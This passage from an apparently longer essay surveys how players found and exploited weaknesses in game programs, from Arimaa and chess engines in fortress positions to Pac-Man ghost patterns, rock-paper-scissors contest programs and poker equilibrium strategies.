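| 2006 | Bomb | 8–1 | Camel, lost |
| 2007 | Bomb | 8–1 | Cat, dog, horse and camel, all won |
| 2008 | Bomb | 9–0 | – |
| 2009 | Clueless | 7–2 | Horse, won; dog, lost |
| 2010 | Marwin | 6–3 | Dog, lost |
| 2011 | Marwin | 8–1 | Cat, lost |
| 2012 | Briareus | 6–3 | Cat, won |
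| 2013 | Marwin | 8–1 | Cat and horse, both won |
| 2014 | Ziltoid | 7–2 | – |
| 2015 | Sharp | 2–7 | – |

In the first 11 matches, people won 82 games and lost 15. They gave a handicap in 13 of those games and won nine of them. In 2007 Juhnke started one game without a dog, another without a horse and a third without his camel, the second-strongest piece, and won all three.

Bomb, which Fotland also wrote, comes closest to showing how a program's standing falls as its opponents gain experience. According to Juhnke, within a few months of Arimaa's publication in late 2002, Fotland had an engine that played as well as any human. By February 2004, Syed could beat Bomb eight times in a row. Fotland stopped working on it after 2005, but it remained the best program until 2008, so people had about three years to practise against much the same opponent. From 2006 to 2008 it won only two of 27 Challenge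 games, one of them with an extra camel. Fotland (2015) sums up its record as five wins in the computer competition and five losses to people.

These results do not show how much people learned about Bomb in particular and how much they learned about Arimaa in general. The game was new, and Juhnke thinks people recovered their lead by discovering strategies that nobody knew at first. Many of these strategies would also have worked against human opponents.

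The 2014 match gives some evidence that knowledge of programs in particular helped. One defender, Max Manual, specialised in beating computers. He ranked 73rd, though he had played too few games against people for the ranking to be accurate. He won two of his three games against Ziltoid, the same score as a defender ranked 12th.

Players also used an exploit that Wu calls a swindle. A player in a hopeless position would give up a lot of material to get a rabbit close to the far side. Most strong programs added up their evaluation terms, much as Shannon's formula did, so they counted the captured pieces at full value. But pieces on the other side of an Arimaa board are too slow to help when a rabbit is about to reach its goal. The program would take the material and sometimes lose a game it had been winning.

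### How Sharp won

David Wu, who later wrote the Go engine KataGo, first entered his program Sharp in the competition in 2008. It won the computer championship in 2011 and 2014. In 2015 it won 18 games in a row across that championship and a preliminary fast tournament, then scored 28–2 in screening games against people. In the Challenge it won its first six games, enough to win the match against each of the three defenders, and finished 7–2. It lost one game each to Mathew Brown, the reigning world champion, and Jean Daligault, who had won the title six times.

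Sharp was still a classical engine. Its hand-written evaluation function had thousands of lines of code and hundreds of numerical settings. Wu credits much of Sharp's improvement to better ways of deciding which moves to search deeply.

For the position on the board, Sharp ranked the moves using a model trained on thousands of expert games. The model gave each feature of a move, such as capturing a horse, a strength γ. It multiplied the strengths of a move's features to get the move's weight, and estimated the chance that an expert would play it as

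P(move) = weight of the move / sum of the weights of all legal moves.

A move with two features of strengths 3 and 2 has a weight of 6. If all the weights add to 60, the model gives that move a 10% chance. In games it had not trained on, the model placed the expert's choice in the top 1% of moves 81% of the time and in the top 20% more than 99% of the time. Sharp could therefore search the lower-ranked moves less deeply with little risk. But ranking took about a tenth of a second per position, far too long to repeat throughout the search.

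Wu's solution, completed for 2015, was a set of rules that generated promising moves directly, such as defending a weak trap or rescuing a threatened piece. He compared Sharp's suggestions with experts' moves, looked for cases where the rules missed something important, and added rules to cover those cases. The finished rules produced only about 3% of legal moves but kept about 97% of the gain in score that the experts' moves offered over passing. They raised Sharp's rating by 80 points in games against its older versions.

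He also changed how the program searched a turn. Earlier versions searched one step at a time, so after trying a promising four-step move, they had to examine every other move with the same first step before trying another first step. From 2014, Sharp could try complete moves first and return to the less promising steps later, at a reduced depth.

The evaluation function gained three important new terms:

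- One rewarded a player for placing pieces near the enemy pieces they could beat most efficiently, such as a camel near a horse. It was worth nearly 80 rating points.
- Another penalised a player for crowding strong pieces into one part of the board, and was worth about 35 points. Wu admitted that it still disagreed with experts in some positions.
- The third dealt with swindles and was worth about 15 points.

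To prevent swindles, Wu stopped treating material and an immediate threat to win as amounts to be added together. The program estimated g, the chance that Gold's threats would soon decide the game in Gold's favour, and s, the same chance for Silver. It converted the usual sum of terms into p, Gold's chance of winning if neither attack succeeded. The final score was

g + p(1 − g − s).

As an invented example, suppose Gold can capture a piece and raise p to 0.95, but the capture gives Silver's rabbits a 40% chance of winning at once. With g at zero, the capture scores 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57. A safer move that leaves p at 0.80 and s at 0.05 scores 0.76, so the program chooses the safer move. If it considered only p, it would capture the piece.

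This patch was more general than Hyatt's detectors for the Mercilous attack because it didn't depend on a particular arrangement of pieces. Its small gain in testing may understate its value against people, because Wu tested it against older versions of Sharp, which weren't especially likely to try a swindle.

Wu also looked for blind spots himself. He had Sharp search only four steps ahead (one turn), so that it chose whichever move its evaluation function rated highest. These games often exposed odd evaluations that a deeper search would have hidden. He then adjusted the function, checked that he had not caused new problems, and tested the change over a few thousand games.

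Tests against older versions did not always predict results against other opponents. Between 2012 and 2014, Sharp gained about 200 points in these tests, but its rating on the Arimaa website at the Challenge's time limit rose by only 55. Over the next year it gained about 400 points in the tests and 315 on the website. In a profile by Harvard's engineering school, Wu attributed a huge improvement that year to an experiment that happened to work.

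### What the defenders could not do

Sharp's win shows that an engine with a hand-written evaluation can beat strong players even when nobody may patch it during the match. It doesn't show that Sharp had no exploitable weakness, because the defenders had far less time to find one than Bomb's opponents had. According to *The 2015 Arimaa World Computer Championship*, the finals were due to end by 15 March, and Sharp won the Challenge on 18 April. People could study the previous year's version for longer, but the new one was about 400 rating points stronger, which corresponds to winning ten games for every one lost.

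The match was also only nine games long, so a program exactly as strong as its opponents would have had about a 9% chance of winning at least seven. The screening results make a lucky win less likely, but people beat Sharp twice in the screening and twice in the match. Those four wins may have come from a weakness that people could have exploited again, or just from good play.

Wu himself thought Sharp had probably needed some luck. He considered it competitive with the best players, perhaps even favoured against them, but not yet clearly dominant, and he knew it judged openings poorly. In July 2015, Sharp, with some human help, began an exhibition game against a team that included many top players. Each side had a week per move, and Wu thought the team was probably the favourite. The Challenge had closed by then, so its defenders never got a rematch against Sharp after a year of practice.

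## The engine that would not accept a draw, 2007 to 2008, and fortresses since

The people who beat HandTalk and Bomb had learned many small weaknesses over many games. In 2007 and 2008, opponents of Rybka, the top chess engine of the time, used a single weakness to win games that should have been drawn. It involved fortresses, defensive set-ups that the other side cannot break even with more material. Such games normally end in a draw under the fifty-move rule, but when Rybka scored itself ahead, it weakened its own position to keep the game going, and sometimes lost.

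### Why an engine gives up a pawn to avoid a draw

Suppose an engine facing a fortress scores its position at +1.5 and searches 20 plies ahead. (The figures are invented.) It then goes wrong in these steps:

1. The engine finds no way forward, so it moves its pieces back and forth. Every line it searches ends in much the same position, and the score stays at +1.5.
2. After about forty moves without a capture or pawn move, the search reaches the fiftieth. Lines that continue in the same way now end in a draw, which scores 0.
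3. A capture or pawn move would restart the count. The only one available is to push a pawn to a square where the opponent can take it. This costs a point, but it removes the draw from the search, and the score is +0.5.
4. Since +0.5 is higher than 0, the engine gives up the pawn. It can wait until just before the limit, because the sacrifice scores the same now or later.
5. Up to fifty moves later, the engine faces the same choice. A second pawn would bring the score down to −0.5, so this time it accepts the draw, if it can still get one.

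In general, an engine with a score of s will accept any loss c to avoid a draw as long as s − c is higher than its score for a draw. If the position is really a draw, the engine has no real lead to give up. A penalty for draws makes this worse. With the penalty of 0.66 of a pawn that Crafty sometimes used against people, the engine in the example would give up the second pawn too.

The engine applies the fifty-move rule correctly, but it makes a mistake because it combines the rule with a score that is too high. A program without the rule would have kept moving its pieces back and forth until someone claimed the draw. The score also drops suddenly at the limit, as in Berliner's blemish effect, but his remedy, making the change gradual, would not help here. If the score shrank steadily from +1.5 to 0 over the fifty moves, it would fall below +0.5 on the 34th. Giving up the pawn would reset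 the count, so the engine would do it sooner.

### Game four in Mexico City

In September 2007, Rybka played a ten-game match against another engine, Zappa, in Mexico City for a $10,000 prize. Levy, the first master of anti-computer chess, was the arbiter. The match was tied after three games.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Zappa versus Rybka 2007* gives the moves of the fourth game. From move 52, Rybka had a queen and five pawns against two rooks, a bishop and one pawn. In *What a way to win*, Doggers attributes Rybka's positive score to a lead in material, but both sides had 14 points on Shannon's scale. Rybka must have used different piece values or given a large bonus for position. Three of its pawns were passed, which engines usually reward.

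Doggers was standing next to the board when Rybka's operator offered a draw at around move 100. Zappa's operator, Erdogan Günes, declined, although Doggers thought Zappa had no winning chances. Günes explained on the spot that the fifty-move limit was near and that Rybka, because its score was above zero, would give up a pawn to avoid a draw.

Rybka had last moved a pawn on move 60, so its 110th move would have completed the fifty moves needed for a draw. On move 109 it pushed a pawn to h6, where a rook took it. Eleven moves later it pushed another pawn, to f6. This won Zappa's last pawn, but Rybka lost two of its own on moves 121 and 122. That left it with a queen and two pawns (11 points) against two rooks and a bishop (13 points). Zappa captured the last two pawns and gave checkmate on move 180.

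Günes had predicted the first sacrifice, but the fifty-move limit does not explain the push to f6, because the count had just restarted. Rybka might still have drawn after losing the first pawn. Günes risked very little by declining the draw, because Zappa would still have had its fortress if Rybka had not given up the pawn.

Zappa won the match by 5½ to 4½, so a draw in this game would have left the score at 5–5. The program had built the fortress, but a person supplied the knowledge of how Rybka would respond to it. The operators could agree to a draw only after Levy, the arbiter, had checked that both engines scored the position as drawn, and either operator was free to refuse.

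### Nakamura's 271-move win

People could exploit the same weakness without their own engine. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had already worked out how to draw by blocking the position. A reader of the chess writer Dana Mackenzie described watching him play a computer at very fast time limits. Nakamura gave up material to lock the pawns, then drew under the fifty-move rule despite being a piece or two behind. The computer was rated 3600 and Nakamura 3300. Under the standard formula, a player rated 300 points lower is expected to score about 15% of the points, so he gained rating points from every draw.

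In *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Copeland remembers watching several masters get draws this way on the Internet Chess Club. They then found ways to win by trial and error, because the engine repeated its strategic mistakes from game to game. In 2008 Nakamura beat Rybka in a game with three minutes per side for all moves.

The game began with the Grob, a weak opening, but Nakamura didn't try to exploit it. He let Rybka push its pawns forward until they blocked the whole board. Then he twice gave up a rook for a lesser piece. He lost about four points on Shannon's scale, but his rooks had no open lines and could do very little. The sacrifices also raised Rybka's score, which made it more likely to avoid a draw.

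As the fifty-move limit approached, Rybka opened the position with a pawn move, the only way to restart the count. Copeland considers that move a serious error. Rybka then missed a chance to set up a fortress of its own, and Nakamura broke through. He promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens, apparently for fun, and gave checkmate on move 271.

Rybka had very little time left when it missed the fortress. Three minutes for 271 moves is about two-thirds of a second per move, so a slower game might have ended in a draw. The pawn move that opened the position is more like the Zappa game, because it followed directly from the scores.

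An engine can also put off the draw without harming itself. Mackenzie blundered away two exchanges against Fritz 7 in 2004, but blocked the position by move 45. Fritz made pawn moves on moves 94 and 142, each just before the fifty-move limit, and the game ended in a draw on move 192. Both pawn moves were harmless and only made the game longer. The exploit works only in positions where every move that restarts the count worsens the engine's position.

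### What Rybka's team changed

*The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match* (Larry Kaufman, 2008) reported on the Rybka team's progress with blocked positions. In September 2008 Rybka played eight games against Vadim Milov, then 28th in the world. Milov had White in the first two games, Rybka started the next two without its f-pawn, and in the last four it gave up a rook for a knight before the first move. Milov won 4½ to 3½.

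One of the games without the f-pawn became closed early. Milov slowly prepared an attack on the kingside, where he had the extra pawn, and Rybka made waiting moves until it was too late to do anything else. Deep Thought had lost to Johansen in much the same way in 1991.

Kaufman wrote that the new version, Rybka 3, was much better than earlier ones at avoiding blocked positions, especially with a high setting for "contempt", a penalty for draws like the one in Crafty. But Rybka still tended to close the position when it was behind in material, as it was at the start of the handicap games. An engine that scores its position at −1 prefers a draw, which scores 0, and locked pawns make a draw more likely. Against Milov, locked pawns also led to the kind of game that he could play better than Rybka.

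Kaufman thought a higher contempt setting might have prevented some of the blocking moves, and he wanted the team to do more to avoid closed positions. His list of improvements did not address the decision Rybka had faced against Zappa, when the position was already blocked and the fifty-move count was running out. A higher contempt setting would probably make Rybka reach such positions less often but give up more to avoid a draw when it did.

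Milov believed he could play a competitive match without a material handicap, as long as he always had White. He wanted a copy of the program, similar hardware and about a month to prepare. Kaufman doubted that anybody could score more than about 30% under those conditions, even after a lot of preparation.

### Why a longer search barely changes the score

Mackenzie later gave Fritz 9 a position from his blocked game. It put White 2.6 pawns ahead and kept that score after 15 minutes. He thought any person could see within 15 seconds that White could not break through. On reflection he found some ideas White could still try, but did not think they would work.

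If neither side can change anything important, every line ends with the same material, so a deeper search returns the same score. To find the draw, the engine has to show that the stronger side cannot avoid repeating positions, or search to the fifty-move limit, which is 100 plies away just after a capture. Even with only two moves to consider at each turn, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, lines of that length, although many lead to the same positions.

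Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, used this lack of change as a warning sign. An engine's score normally rises in a winnable position as deeper search finds progress towards the win, but it stays level in a fortress. In one of their examples, taken from an endgame manual by Mark Dvoretsky, White can capture a queen with a knight, and all the leading programs did so. Black recaptures and soon has a fortress with a bishop against White's queen. Rybka put White's lead at between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 plies. White could have won by leaving the queen alone and bringing the king and knight round to capture a pawn.

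Their method has four steps:

1. Search the position to one depth after another and record the scores of the best moves.
2. If the top score is high but stops changing, and several moves have almost the same score, suspect a fortress.
3. Calculate an exact score for every legal move at each depth. Engines normally save time by dropping a move as soon as they can show that it is worse than the best one so far.
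4. Look for a move whose score keeps rising, even if it is still below the others, and search it further.

They tried steps 3 and 4 on a position in which White wins by sacrificing two of the last three pawns. In normal use, Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice even after a 30-ply search. When it had to score every move exactly, it ranked the sacrifice first at 17 plies. The sacrifice's score had been rising since the shallowest searches, so the method could have pointed to the move much earlier. Scoring all the moves to 12 plies took less than ten seconds.

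Guid and Bratko then ran Rybka and another leading engine, Houdini, on 12 positions that Dvoretsky had identified as fortresses. The scores levelled off in all 12. This supports the idea, but the test contained no won positions, so it does not show how often the method would give a false alarm.

Their own article contains two cases where it would. In the position with the pawn sacrifices, the scores are level although White can win. The other case is king and rook against king, an elementary win. A 2006 version of Rybka scored every winning position in this ending at 4.92 once it searched at least four plies, so the scores did not show whether it was getting closer to checkmate. At ten plies it failed to win 19 of 100 games within the fifty-move limit. At two plies the fault disappeared and it won every game. Later versions did not have the fault. A level score therefore means that the engine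 has found no way to make progress, but does not prove that none exists.

### Penrose's position

In 2017 the physicist Roger Penrose published a position that is an extreme example of this failure. Besides the kings, Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, and White has four pawns. Black is 29 points ahead on Shannon's scale, but the game is a draw.

The draw is easy to prove. White's pawns leave Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns unable to move, so Black can move only the three bishops. All three are on dark squares, so they cannot capture White's pawns, which stand on light squares. As long as White's king also stays on light squares, the bishops can never attack it or take away its next move. White can keep moving the king until the fifty-move rule ends the game.

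In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) included this position in a set of 53 they called the Penrose set, along with fortresses from Guid and Bratko's article and many variations of their own. They noted that a web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, recognised the draw when Black had one bishop instead of three, even with the queen and both rooks still on the board, but failed to do so when Black had two. They suggested that the engine might go wrong above a certain lead in material. Extra bishops also add many more lines to the search, so the lead may not be the only cause.

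In the main tests, an engine counted as solving a position if its estimate of the result after a search was close enough to the correct one. Short searches lasted two minutes and long ones 20 minutes for Stockfish and for Crystal, a version of Stockfish with special code for fortresses. AlphaZero, a DeepMind engine that learned chess by playing itself, examined one million or 100 million lines.

| Engine | Penrose set, short search | Penrose set, long search | Lichess puzzles, long search |
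|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% | 99.7% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% | 99.9% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% | 99.9% |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% | 93.7% |
| Diverse team, main player | 40.9% | 50.3% | 96.1% |
| Diverse team, one player selected | 41.5% | 49.7% | 97.8% |
| Diverse team, any player correct | 43.4% | 54.7% | 98.6% |

The puzzles from the website Lichess are difficult but more ordinary, and Stockfish had checked their solutions, so its near-perfect results on them are unsurprising. With ten times as long to search the Penrose set, Stockfish 8 solved about one more of the 53 positions and Stockfish 15 solved seven or eight more, so a longer search does help some engines. Crystal solved about six more than Stockfish 15 in the short search but only one more in the long search, so its fortress code seems mainly to have saved time.

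The experiment was mainly about the diverse team, ten players that Zahavy and colleagues trained within one neural network. The main player received a reward only for winning, while the other nine also received one for putting their pieces on different squares from their teammates. The researchers hoped that some of the players would understand positions that a single AlphaZero did not. On the Penrose set, this helped only a little. The team did better than AlphaZero in the long search, but selecting a player for each position worked no better than always using the main player. The 54.7% counts a position as solved if any of the ten players got it right, and picking that player requires knowing the answer.

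Training on such positions made a much larger difference. A smaller version of AlphaZero solved only 3.6% of the Penrose set. The researchers then started half of its practice games from positions in this set and another set of hard puzzles, without giving it the answers, and it solved 96.2%. It reached 100% after further changes to the training. The last change was to start some games with the fifty-move count already well advanced, which brought the draw closer and made it easier for the program to learn that these positions lead to one.

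The program learned less about fortresses in general than these figures suggest. When it practised on 36 positions chosen at random, it solved 88% of the other 17, but most of those were variations of positions it had already seen. When the researchers left Penrose's main position and all its variations out of the practice set, it solved only 12% of them. Training an engine on known fortresses can therefore remove those blind spots but do little to help it with unfamiliar ones.

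### Stockfish and Leela from 2024 to 2026

By 2024 one top engine could use a fortress against another. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game between Stockfish, which by then had a neural network as its evaluation function, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. Leela was losing but set up a fortress. Stockfish evaluated its advantage at 7 pawns after examining 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A score of +3 normally means a better than 99% chance of winning, but the game ended in a draw.

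Monroe and Chalmers, who had trained the network that Leela used, ran a larger network on the same position without any search. It assigned 93% probability to the only drawing move and estimated a 76% chance of a draw. In another game, Leela trapped a white rook on b3 with a pawn move. Once this idea became possible, the larger network gave Black a 40% chance of winning. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn on b2, which gave the rook a way out, the figure fell to 17%, even though White now had less material. The network had learned to take the trapped rook into account. But Monroe and Chalmers chose these games as illustrations, so the games do not show how often Leela evaluates fortresses correctly.

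Stockfish's developers were still adjusting how it handles the fifty-move rule in 2025. Nonlinear2 (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250830-1305*, changed when the engine may rely on its table of positions it has already examined. If many moves have passed without a capture or pawn move, and the stored best move is one of these, Stockfish now searches again in some cases instead of reusing the result. This is probably because a move that restarts the count can be worth much more near the limit than it was earlier. In a test of 187,956 games against the previous version, the new version scored 50.15%, a gain of about one rating point. Games between two nearly identical programs would show little of the change's value against an opponent trying to exploit the rule.

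The Stockfish team announced a more general improvement with version 18 in 2026. A feature called correction history compares the evaluation function's scores with the search results and adjusts the scores of similar positions. If the search repeatedly returns lower scores than the function for positions with a certain pawn structure, the engine can lower its scores for that structure before it chooses a move. According to the team, this and other changes to the search make version 18 significantly better at evaluating fortresses. The announcement gives an overall gain of up to 46 rating points but no separate figure for fortresses.

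Hobbyists have also tried to detect a lack of progress directly. Corbit (2026), in *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement*, posted experimental code that counts how many turns in a row neither side's score has improved. When the count is high, the engine takes fewer shortcuts in its search. Guid and Bratko had looked for the same sign by comparing scores between searches of different depths, while this code checks for it along a single line of moves.

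In the same discussion, another user tested engines on a composed position that White can draw with precise play. Crystal 9 scored it as 3 pawns in Black's favour at one point, but reached a score of zero after about 25 seconds and 1.2 billion positions. Two more attempts took 9 and 18 seconds. Leela chose the correct first move at once, but its score did not show a draw until the tester had played through the solution to move 10. A March 2026 version of Stockfish did not score the position correctly until the tester had played the first eight moves. It then kept the correct score when the tester returned to the original position, because it had stored the result.

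## Predictable opponents, random play and strategies that cannot be beaten, 1980 to 2017

Günes predicted one of Rybka's moves, the pawn sacrifice just before the fifty-move limit. In the arcade game Pac-Man, released in 1980, good players could predict nearly everything their opponents did. The player steers Pac-Man through a maze of 244 dots while four ghosts chase him. The ghosts move by fixed rules, so a player who makes the same turns at the same moments meets them in the same places every time.

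Pac-Man players memorised whole routes, which they called patterns. Pittman (2015), in *The Pac-Man Dossier*, uses the game's machine code to explain why these worked. On the first level, the ghosts alternate between seven seconds of keeping away from Pac-Man and 20 seconds of chasing him, and the third ghost usually leaves its pen when he has eaten 30 dots. After Pac-Man eats one of the four large dots, the ghosts turn blue, and a pseudo-random number generator, a calculation whose results look random, picks their direction at each junction. But the game restarts the generator from the same number at the start of every level and after every lost life, so the blue ghosts repeat their routes too.

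Patterns required precise timing. If Pac-Man turned a few pixels late, he could reach the next part of the maze at the wrong moment, and the ghosts might then take different paths. Players who relied on patterns often did not know how to escape after a mistake. Pittman contrasts them with Billy Mitchell, whom he credits with the first perfect score, in 1999. Mitchell used no patterns because he had learned how each ghost behaved.

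StrategyWiki's *Ms. Pac-Man* reports that patterns had badly reduced the original game's earnings, presumably because skilled players could play for hours on one coin. In Ms. Pac-Man, the sequel, ghosts head for randomly chosen corners at the start of each board. Set Side B's *What's So Random About Ms. Pac-Man* notes that this period is short, but the ghosts make enough random choices in it to spoil a memorised route. They then go back to chasing, so a player like Mitchell, who understands how they chase, loses much less from the change than one who knows only a route.

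### Best response and exploitability

An opponent who knows a player's whole strategy can choose a best response, meaning a strategy that wins as much as possible against it. If the player's strategy is π, its exploitability is

max over σ of u(σ, π) − v,

where u(σ, π) is the opponent's average winnings from playing strategy σ against π, and v is what the opponent would win if both sides played perfectly.

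In rock-paper-scissors, v is zero because both players have the same options. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, independently each round, and the winner of a round gains one point from the loser. An opponent who plays rock beats scissors and loses to paper, and so gains s − p on average. Paper gains r − s, and scissors gains p − r. The exploitability is the largest of these:

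max(s − p, r − s, p − r).

A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an informed opponent wins every round. A player who chooses rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60% loses an average of 0.4 points a round to an opponent who always plays rock. Exploitability is zero only when all three probabilities are one third. The opponent's average gains from always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive.

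The even mix doesn't win anything on average either, even against an opponent who always plays rock. A player who suspects such an opponent could use the even mix 90% of the time and play paper the other 10%. This gains an average of 0.1 points a round if the guess is right, but loses 0.1 points a round to an opponent who switches to scissors.

The choices also have to be unpredictable. A player who repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order uses each a third of the time, but an opponent who notices the order can win every round.

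### Programs that predict each other

In September 1999, Darse Billings of the University of Alberta organised a programming contest in rock-paper-scissors, also called RoShamBo, with 1,000 rounds per match. In the newsgroup thread *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings (1999) advised people not to enter a random player because it was sure to finish in the middle. He distinguished "optimal" play, which cannot lose on average, from "maximal" play, which exploits an opponent's weaknesses but risks being outplayed. He also told entrants that the field would include some weak programs, so a program that drew every match could not win.

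The programmer Tim Dierks beat the random player with Nostradamus, a program that worked out the state of the contest's random-number generator and won every round. Billings congratulated him but kept the program out of the official event. The even mix is safe only if the opponent cannot predict the random choices, and a computer's random numbers usually come from a calculation, as they did in Pac-Man.

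Billings posted the code of a predictor that counts the opponent's past moves and plays whatever beats the most common one. It does well against somebody who favours rock. But an opponent who knows the rule can keep the same count, work out the program's next move and beat it every round. If the count leads the program to play paper, the opponent plays scissors until a different move becomes the most common.

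The winner of the contest, Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder, allowed for opponents who did this. Bozsolik, in *Opponent Modelling in RoShamBo*, describes its method. Suppose one of its predictors expects the opponent to play rock:

1. Iocaine Powder can play paper, which beats rock.
2. If the opponent has foreseen the paper, they will play scissors, so Iocaine Powder can play rock.
3. If the opponent has foreseen that too, they will play paper, so Iocaine Powder can play scissors.

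Another step leads back to paper, so there are only three choices. The opponent may also be using the same predictor on Iocaine Powder's moves, so the program applies the predictor to its own past play and works through the same three steps, which gives six choices in all. It records how well each choice would have done so far and uses the one with the best record. It does this for several predictors, one of which guesses at random. Against an opponent that beats all the other predictors, the random guess has the best record, and the program limits its losses by playing randomly.

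Boing Boing (2002) quotes an account saying that Iocaine Powder won all 25 runs of the main tournament in the first contest. By the second contest, in 2000, anyone could read its code. *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* (Bédard-Couture and Kharma) reports that most of the new programs borrowed from Iocaine Powder, which still finished third. The winner, Greenberg, was a direct descendant of it.

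Bozsolik thought that a program written specially to beat Iocaine Powder should succeed, because Iocaine Powder's method was undisguised. An opponent could run a copy of it on the same history and beat whatever move the copy chose, at least until Iocaine Powder began guessing at random. But programs in the contest were not told whom they were playing and had to do well against the whole field, so they could make only limited use of what their authors knew about Iocaine Powder. It therefore lost little, although it was fixed, imperfect and public.

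In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues ran 43 programs from the contests against each other, with 1,000 matches for each pair. The figures below are in points per match. The last column gives each program's average loss to whichever of the 43 did best against it.

| Program | Average result against the field | Loss to its worst opponent |
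|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| Random | 0 | 1 |
| Phasenbott | +232 | 112 |
| Iocaine Powder | +255 | 5 |
| Greenberg | +288 | 4 |

The random player's loss of one point is due to chance, since its true exploitability is zero. Phasenbott, which placed second in the 1999 contest according to the ICGA's *Roshambo*, beat most of the field heavily but lost heavily to at least one program that predicted it better.

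The last column probably understates how exploitable the predictors are, because the opponent that would beat each one by the most may not be among the 43 programs. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning programs against each entry separately, the average loss to the worst opponent rose from 316 points to 420. They also trained a neural network to predict each program's next move from the previous 20 rounds. The network was right 48% to 94% of the time for programs that people had entered in the contest, compared with 33% for a random player.

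People have trouble playing randomly without help. In Billings's thread, Perry Friedman, who ran a rock-paper-scissors program on the web, reported that only 16 of the 43 people who had played it for 500 rounds were ahead in their best run of 500.

### How often to bluff

Poker players also need to be unpredictable, because they cannot see each other's cards. If a player bets only with good cards, the opponent knows to fold when that player bets. A player who bluffs too often will lose to an opponent who calls (matches the bet so that both have to show their cards).

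Suppose there are 2 chips in the pot, and Alice has a winning hand half the time and a losing hand the other half. Bob doesn't know which she has. Alice can bet 2 more chips, and Bob can then call or fold. If she doesn't bet, the better hand takes the pot. Alice always bets her winning hands, so she only has to decide how often to bluff with the losing ones.

| Alice's losing hands | Her average if Bob always folds | Her average if Bob always calls |
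|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 1 | 2 |
| Bluffs half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always bluffs | 2 | 1 |

If Alice never bluffs, Bob can hold her to 1 chip by folding. If she always bluffs, he can do the same by calling. If she bluffs with half her losing hands, she gets 1.5 chips whatever he does. Telling Bob this percentage before the game wouldn't help him, because he still wouldn't know whether she was bluffing this time, and calling and folding would be worth the same to him on average.

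Alice's strategy is part of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game, however much the opponent knows. But it doesn't take full advantage of the opponent's mistakes. If Bob always folds, Alice could earn 2 chips by bluffing every time, but Bob could then exploit her by learning to call.

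### A professional against an early equilibrium program

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and shares five more with the other players. There are four rounds of betting. In the limit version, the rules fix the size of each bet. The two-player limit game has about 10^18 states, far too many to solve at the time. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, Billings, Burch and colleagues (2003) replaced it with smaller games of about 10^7 states. They sorted the possible hands into six or seven groups, treated all hands in a group alike, and allowed three bets a round instead of four. They then calculated equilibrium strategies for the smaller games and used these to play the real one.

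An exact solution to a simplified game can be wrong for the full game. After the first round of betting, the poker program PsOpti1 assumed that each player was equally likely to hold any hand, although a player who has raised twice probably has good cards.

Billings and his colleagues measured results in small bets, the size of a bet in the first two rounds. Anti-Poki, a program written to exploit the university's older program Poki, won 0.385 small bets a hand from it, while PsOpti1 won only 0.047 from Poki. But designing Anti-Poki to beat one opponent had made it weaker against others. It lost to PsOpti1, to two other equilibrium-based programs and to a program that adapted to its opponents.

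Gautam Rao, one of the most successful online players of the time, then played PsOpti1 for Billings and colleagues. He began with his usual aggressive style, which makes most people fold. PsOpti1 often kept calling, sometimes with nothing better than a queen or a jack. After 3,700 hands Rao was 200 small bets behind, and he stopped to rethink. He returned with a less aggressive style and won about 600 small bets over the next 1,100 hands, although he credited some of this to good cards. He also knew that the program did not analyze its opponents' play, so he could test it systematically without worrying that it would detect a pattern in his.

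Rao finished ahead by 0.048 small bets a hand over 7,030 hands, about 340 in total. The result of a single hand typically varies by about six small bets, so the random error over the match was about 0.07 a hand, more than his lead. Billings and colleagues therefore called the result inconclusive, but they believed that an expert who understood the program's design could eventually win 0.20 a hand or more. At 0.20 a hand, the lead would reach twice the random error after about 3,600 hands.

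Billings himself also seems to have improved with practice against another version, PsOpti2. He won 0.017 small bets a hand over his first 1,147 hands and 0.170 over a later 2,880, but the difference could again be due to luck.

Most people did not learn to beat these programs. The human players together lost 0.057 small bets a hand to PsOpti1 over 46,479 hands, a loss about twice the random error. PsOpti1's weaknesses were hard to see because it made random choices and could play the same cards differently each time. One experienced player who had lost a 1,000-hand match thought that "the bot has me figured out now", although the program did not adapt to him.

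### Strong programs that lose more than folding

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. This makes the game far larger, so designers have to leave out most bet sizes as well as group the cards. Suppose a program has calculated replies only to bets of half the pot and the whole pot, and an opponent bets three-quarters. If the program treats this as a half-pot bet, it will call with hands too weak to call the larger bet. An opponent who discovers this can bet three-quarters of the pot with good hands and be called too often. If the program rounds up instead, it folds too often, and the opponent can bluff.

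In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), Lisý and Bowling measured how much poker programs could lose through such gaps. Their exploiter could look up how the program would play every hand it might hold. The exploiter used this to estimate which hands the program was likely to have, then chose the action that would do best if nobody bet again. Because it looked only one decision ahead, a perfect exploiter would win at least as much.

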